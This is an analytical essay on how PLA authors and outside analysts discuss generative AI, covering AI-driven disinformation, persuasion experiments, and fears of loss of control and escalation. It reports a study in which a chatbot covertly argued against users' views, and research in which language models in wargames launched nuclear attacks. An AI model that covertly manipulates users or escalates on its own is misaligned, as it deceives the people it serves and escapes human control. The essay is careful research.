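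Generative AI adds the ability to produce text with little effort and to respond to people. The April 2023 article from the defence electronics institute argued that social bots (automated accounts) could be given personalities and hold long conversations with other users. A June article in the magazine Military Digest argued that better deepfakes would make offensive operations harder to detect.

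Jia and Wang later developed the point about quantity. They argue that a human team produces a few messages without being sure which will work, while software can produce thousands of variants. Most variants will disappear, but audiences will pass on the few that appeal to them, a process they compare to natural selection. To show how easy production had become, Jia and Wang had DeepSeek-R1 write ten false reports about the discovery of alien life, with invented data and interviews. They didn't test whether anyone believed the reports.

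### Experiments on persuasion

Whether the writers feared such campaigns or proposed them, they assumed that chatbots change what people believe. Experiments from 2026 partly support this assumption.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people how far they agreed with a statement about British policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each person then exchanged messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes and gave a new rating. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved people 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did. AI moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did, even though the debaters had helped choose the topics and had researched them in advance.

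The advantage came mainly from the quantity of information. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the team limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. True and false claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up. These results fit Mao's proposal for false statements better than Chen and Xu's picture of a trusted friend, because apparent facts seem to have mattered more than warmth.

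When Hackenburg and colleagues asked the same people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline might matter less in wartime, since a rumour meant to make people flee a city only has to work for a day. But the participants were volunteers who had agreed to a long exchange about policy. They weren't frightened, nobody was telling them to distrust the enemy's messages, and the experiment didn't measure panic or willingness to fight. As the team acknowledges, it is also hard to get people outside a paid study to spend 14 minutes reading a persuader's messages.

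There is little evidence that AI persuasion works outside the laboratory. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) contrasts this lack of evidence with strong experimental results. Before Taiwan's January 2024 election, Taiwanese officials accused China's Ministry of State Security, a civilian agency, of making videos with AI voices and fake presenters to attack President Tsai Ing-wen. Beauchamp-Mustafaga writes that the videos reportedly attracted little attention.

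The closest test of Chen and Xu's fear is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), who randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

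Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. On a finer scale of attitudes, the open conversation still had about ten times the effect. Velez and his colleagues conclude that experiments with open persuasion probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot can't force anyone into such a conversation.

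This result is awkward for Chen and Xu, who worried most about influence that users don't notice, but it isn't conclusive. Few people discuss economic policy with a chatbot every day, so the hidden arguments may have had few chances to work. A slant absorbed from training data would probably be weaker on any one subject than an instruction to argue, but it could affect many subjects over many years and reach everyone who used the model. The participants also had existing opinions to defend, and a "standard answer" might matter most to someone who asks about an unfamiliar event and has no opinion yet.

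The premise about trust has some support, though for a different reason. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed matters of opinion with an AI, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some thought they were talking to a human. Those who knew it was AI argued back less and changed their minds more. They saw little point in trying to persuade a machine, which is different from treating it as a close friend.

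Chen and Xu also told readers not to be deceived by a chatbot's friendly manner. This advice may be cheaper and more useful than a national model. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two studies with a total of 3,208 participants. Some first read a short warning that developers or others can prompt chatbots to persuade, and that the information may then be biased or selective. The warning made them less susceptible to the chatbot's political arguments. Chen and Xu did not ask readers to distrust the developers of Chinese models, but the warning would work just as well for users of those models.

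## How analysts outside China read the articles

Irene Zhang wrote in May 2023 that the Chinese military seemed "quite preoccupied" with the use of generative AI in cognitive warfare. She published translated extracts, so readers could check her view against what each author wrote. The more systematic studies that followed rarely allow this, but Zhang's readers could not tell how many articles she had left out or what those were about.

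In *China's ChatGPT War*, published on 21 August 2023, Josh Baughman of the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute sorted the articles by the uses they described. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How China's PLA Could Use Tech Like ChatGPT* lists the seven areas in which PLA writers thought generative AI could prove decisive: communication between people and machines, decision-making, cyber attack and defence, cognitive warfare, logistics, space, and training. It might, for example, plan supply routes or monitor the health of satellites. Baughman also found three concerns: the PLA lacks accurate combat data, the data it has are hard to interpret, and PLA writers did not yet trust the software.

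A list like this shows the range of ideas but not how much attention each one gets. One lecturer's sentence about satellites is enough to put space on the list, next to a subject that dozens of articles discuss.

Beauchamp-Mustafaga's February 2024 testimony covers only influence operations but draws on a wider range of publications, including military journals, magazines and work from the defence industry. He studied the inputs to these operations, such as theories and technical research, because analysts who start from the fake accounts have to guess at the intentions behind them. PLA authors mainly discussed three tactics: running large networks of automated accounts, offering the public a chatbot with a built-in slant, and turning people against their leaders. He found no direct evidence that the PLA had adopted generative AI for influence operations.

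Takagi (2025), a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, made the most systematic reading. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* examines all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that PLA Daily published in 2023. The newspaper usually prints four every Tuesday and Thursday. Huang and his colleagues, Chen and Xu, Mao, and Wang Ligong and He all published on one of those days, so Takagi's sample should include them. It probably leaves out Wang Wenbo's column, and perhaps also the article in which Shen Zhengzheng and Shu Zhe expressed doubts, which ran on a Friday.

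### From possible uses to weapons work

The Washington Times (2023) covered Baughman's paper the day after its publication and presented ideas as existing programmes, reporting that the PLA "is building AI weapons-related systems" in the seven areas. But software that plans supply routes isn't a weapon, and an article proposing it doesn't show that anyone is building it. The newspaper's quotation on cyber warfare is a prediction that hackers will use generative AI to write malicious code, and it doesn't identify the hackers as Chinese.

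A passage about dividing society changed the most. The magazine said that PLA writers "discuss using AI" to "divide society and overthrow the regime". The Washington Times added the claim of a plan, writing that the PLA "plans to use AI" for this purpose. It also inserted "[an enemy]" before the word "government", which is a reasonable gloss because Irene Zhang's translation of what appears to be the same passage refers to a "target country".

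Irene Zhang had a third reading, that the passage's author clearly implied the United States would do these things to others. English-speaking readers could therefore find the same lines presented as an American threat in May and a Chinese plan in August. Her reading is also uncertain, because the translated passage names no attacker and the American programme it mentions next is for getting intelligence to soldiers, which has little to do with propaganda.

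The Washington Times reported the PLA's fears that AI systems might escape control, prove untrustworthy or be penetrated by an enemy, but much further down the story than its claims about weapons. At the end of the story, the China specialist Rick Fisher cited China's progress in military AI to argue for more American tactical nuclear weapons.

Baughman had also gone beyond the articles, telling Air & Space Forces Magazine that mass disinformation was "something they can do today". Beauchamp-Mustafaga made a similar claim about ability, citing the work of Li Bicheng, who spent most of a career at PLA research institutes. By 2016 Li was designing a system to create and distribute fake posts. In 2019 Li and two co-authors complained that the PLA's posts were mechanical, ignored differences of personality, occupation and age, and were easy to spot and delete. Generative AI is well suited to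 fixing those problems, but Li's interest doesn't show that the PLA has used it to do so.

### Misplaced quotations

Two of the strongest quotations in Baughman's paper come from China Youth Daily, the newspaper of the Communist Youth League. An officer may have written them, since officers also publish in civilian newspapers, but PLA editors were not responsible for the text. Attributing them to the military press is an easy mistake because China Military Online republishes articles from other outlets.

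Baughman also attributes the line about dividing society to Shen Bilong, whose article appeared on 11 April 2023. Irene Zhang's translation places it in Mao Weihao's article, published two days later. Mao is the likelier author, because Beauchamp-Mustafaga independently cites his article for a similar argument about turning people against their leaders. But both articles may contain the line, since PLA-linked authors do reuse text. Beauchamp-Mustafaga found two who had each published the same article twice within a few months, so anyone counting articles may count one person's opinion twice.

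Even when an article is correctly attributed, it can be unclear how far its author speaks for the institution. Haver warns that the PLA articles, research papers and patents in *Artificial Eyes* do not necessarily represent official policy, and treats them as evidence of what particular people and organizations are exploring. Takagi is less careful, writing that "the PLA is deeply aware" of AI's dangers although the evidence is a set of signed articles. Zhang Tong had similarly generalized from one lecturer to the armed forces in reporting on the "first public discussion".

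### "Foreign militaries believe"

Huang Yanlong, Wu Qiong and Jiang Rilie wrote that "foreign militaries believe" in collecting personal and financial data for cognitive warfare, and that "foreign militaries believe" spreading certain ideologies can cause social disorder. Irene Zhang pointed out that the article does not specify whether the PLA hopes to use these methods or expects others to use them against China.

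There is evidence for both readings. The phrase appears only twice in the translated passages. Elsewhere the three researchers explain in their own voice how personalized content saves effort and how to make important people doubt their country's decisions about a war. In the title of an article published five days earlier, Jiang asks how to achieve "precision strikes". Yet the translated passages never recommend that the PLA do any of this, and some read like a warning, such as the description of people who slowly lose their ability to judge information.

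PLA researchers often credit the US military with the idea that the human mind is a domain of war, but Beauchamp-Mustafaga thinks their interest comes from fear for the Party's rule, which grew when social media helped protesters overthrow governments in the Arab Spring. The US Department of Defense adds that Beijing regards its influence operations against perceived subversion as defensive. A writer who holds that view can move from describing an enemy's method to proposing a Chinese one without noticing the change of subject. Two writers in the magazine Military Correspondent did so in a single sentence in 2022, when they wrote that Western smears obliged China to have the courage to use social bots against the enemy.

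Beauchamp-Mustafaga therefore argues that a focus on the American threat should not be "exculpatory". This is partly right, because the PLA already runs influence operations online and the articles show that some of its researchers understand the new tools. But if every warning were read as evidence of a plan, no article could count as evidence against offensive intent, and an American officer who described Russian disinformation would fall under the same suspicion.

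An article's value as evidence depends partly on whether the author's unit would carry out the work it describes. In October 2018, researchers at Base 311, the PLA's only known operational unit for influence operations, published an article on the equipment such operations needed, naming social media platforms popular in Taiwan. Taiwan later accused the PLA of interfering in its elections that year, though it released no specific evidence. Beauchamp-Mustafaga thinks the article probably reflected preparations for that interference. By contrast, researchers in the Strategic Support Force, which then included Base 311, had published relatively little on generative AI by early 2024. This may reflect slow adoption or secrecy, but it makes the lecturers' articles weaker evidence of a coming operation.

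### Decision-making and cognitive warfare

Takagi's counts seem to contradict Irene Zhang's reading, because he found almost three times as many articles on decision-making as on cognitive operations. Of the roughly 370 theory articles, 132 mentioned military uses of AI, including 40 on decision-making, 27 on unmanned weapons, 14 on cognitive operations and 10 on situational awareness (knowing where forces are and what they are doing).

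The articles on military decision-making were often more ambitious than Mao's proposals. Some authors expected AI to take over decision-making in three phases. At first, a commander would ask a language model about similar wars in history. Later, the model would write whole operational plans from the commander's guidance, and finally AI would dominate decisions from planning to combat. To support the last phase, they noted that AI had outscored 90% of candidates in the US bar exam and inferred that it could surpass most commanders. The inference is weak because an exam has fixed questions and known answers, and no opponent is trying to deceive the candidate.

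But Takagi counted articles about every kind of AI, including the software in drones, while Irene Zhang was interested in ChatGPT. At least four of the thirteen ChatGPT-related articles from spring 2023, nearly a third, were mainly about cognitive warfare or disinformation, compared with about a ninth of Takagi's 132. Mao's article was partly about these topics. The numbers are small, but they suggest that ChatGPT's fluent writing did turn writers' attention towards persuasion, though it did not make persuasion the PLA press's main interest in AI.

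The purpose of a study also affects what its author sees in an article. Haver was looking for intelligence uses and found only four PLA Daily articles that directly discussed the consequences of generative AI for intelligence. One was a 2020 article about deepfakes. Another was Mao's, which Irene Zhang had presented as an article about cognitive warfare. Mao's article discusses intelligence in some paragraphs and cognitive warfare in others.

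### The "Party problem"

China's rules for public chatbots took effect on 15 August 2023, six days before Baughman's paper came out. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "socialist core values" and forbids content that incites people to subvert state power. Baughman saw a "Party problem" here that PLA writers had not mentioned, since a model that must repeat the Party's version of events may give its users bad information. The paper cites a Chinese chief executive's joke that the country's models can't count to ten because eight and nine recall the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989.

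The rules do little to restrict an army's use of generative AI. Article 2 exempts organizations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China. Baughman also told Air & Space Forces Magazine that purely technical uses should not suffer. A model that forecasts fuel demand, for example, does not need to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. However, the PLA also adapts models that Chinese companies have trained to satisfy the censors, and the exemption does not undo that training.

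The damage is more likely in intelligence and propaganda. Haver warns that a model trained to follow Party ideology, or trained on slanted reports, could make analysis less objective. For example, it might understate public support for Taiwan's government because its training reports did. In influence operations, Beauchamp-Mustafaga notes that even covert Chinese messages abroad seem to stay within the Party's approved positions. Officials might avoid generative AI because they fear what it could write, or pay for a politically reliable model that performs worse. A fake American account is more believable if it sometimes criticizes China, but a politically reliable model may refuse to write that criticism.

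PLA writers appear not to have written about the subject since then. Wang and colleagues found nothing specifically about developing "politically reliable" AI in the 2024 and 2025 journals and news reports they reviewed for RAND. They suggest that the PLA may assume its systems meet political requirements. A Party newspaper also seems unlikely to print an officer's argument that Party doctrine makes military software less accurate, so the lack of such articles is weak evidence of what officers think.

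### Loss of control and escalation

Takagi read many PLA Daily articles from 2023 in which writers warned of uncontrolled AI and accidental war. The writers feared that unmanned weapons might act against their operators' intentions or strike first by mistake, and that fighting might move faster than political leaders could make decisions. Takagi found these warnings similar to those in American writing, and gives no count of them.

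Takagi found that PLA writers, though aware of the danger, still expected AI to create new forms of war and wanted to design those forms before an opponent did. They compared the problems of present-day warfare to horse manure in early twentieth-century London, which had 300,000 horses on its streets. Nobody solved that problem directly, because cars replaced the horses. The comparison might apply to a shortage of drone pilots, which autonomous drones would make irrelevant, but not to loss of control, which the new weapons would create.

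Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng went further in describing the dangers in January 2025. In *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, they accept that AI on a par with humans could prevent some wars by reducing misjudgement, but argue that precise predictions could also make leaders overconfident. If the new weapons favour the attacker, each side's best defence is to strike first, which makes war more likely. They expect such weapons to spread more easily than nuclear, biological or chemical ones, and expect some countries to deploy them before they are ready.

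Rong and Hu cite research in which language models playing wargames "suddenly launched nuclear attacks", even from a neutral posture, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who said he had never seen something more intelligent controlled by something less intelligent. They conclude that AI must remain under human control, but they also urge readers to embrace the technology boldly and guard against an enemy using it in a surprise attack. Their article supports Takagi, but Hu had already insisted on human control in March 2023, so it is partly just more evidence of one general's views. The article's English translator saw no follow-up to it. PLA writers turned instead to practical subjects such as procurement and the use of DeepSeek.

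Wang and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion in March 2026. They found little about uncontrolled AI, escalation or the spread of weapons of mass destruction. They could not tell whether PLA researchers lacked interest, discussed these subjects in secret journals, or left them to civilian specialists. The two studies used very different material:

| | Takagi | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
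| Period | January to December 2023 | January 2024 to July 2025 |
| Material | Military theory articles in PLA Daily | 16 mostly technical journals, plus news and commentary |
| Size | About 370 articles, 132 of them on military AI | More than 100 articles |
| Selection | Every theory article | A list of journals that grew during the research, and keyword searches of the news |

The journals include Tactical Missile Technology, Control Theory and Applications, and Pattern Recognition and Artificial Intelligence. An engineer who writes there about tracking a ship has little reason to discuss nuclear escalation, and neither does an American engineer writing in a similar journal. For some articles, Wang and colleagues had only an abstract or a summary, so they would have missed any warning near the end of the full text.

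The analysts' own examples also include a partial exception. Shi Haiming and colleagues at the National University of Defense Technology warned in 2024 that autonomous weapons would make it easier for a "hegemonic country" to intervene abroad, and so threaten regional stability. This is a concern about escalation, but it attributes the danger to the United States, whereas Rong and Hu's argument about striking first applies to any country that has the weapons, including China.

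Takagi's claim that PLA theorists know about these risks is therefore well supported, and the RAND study doesn't refute it. Wang and colleagues show that the risks rarely appear in the technical research, where engineers would have to deal with them. Interest may also have declined after 2023, as the lack of follow-up to Rong and Hu suggests, but the findings could also differ because the studies examined different material. Applying Takagi's method to PLA Daily's theory articles from 2024 and 2025 would help distinguish between these explanations.
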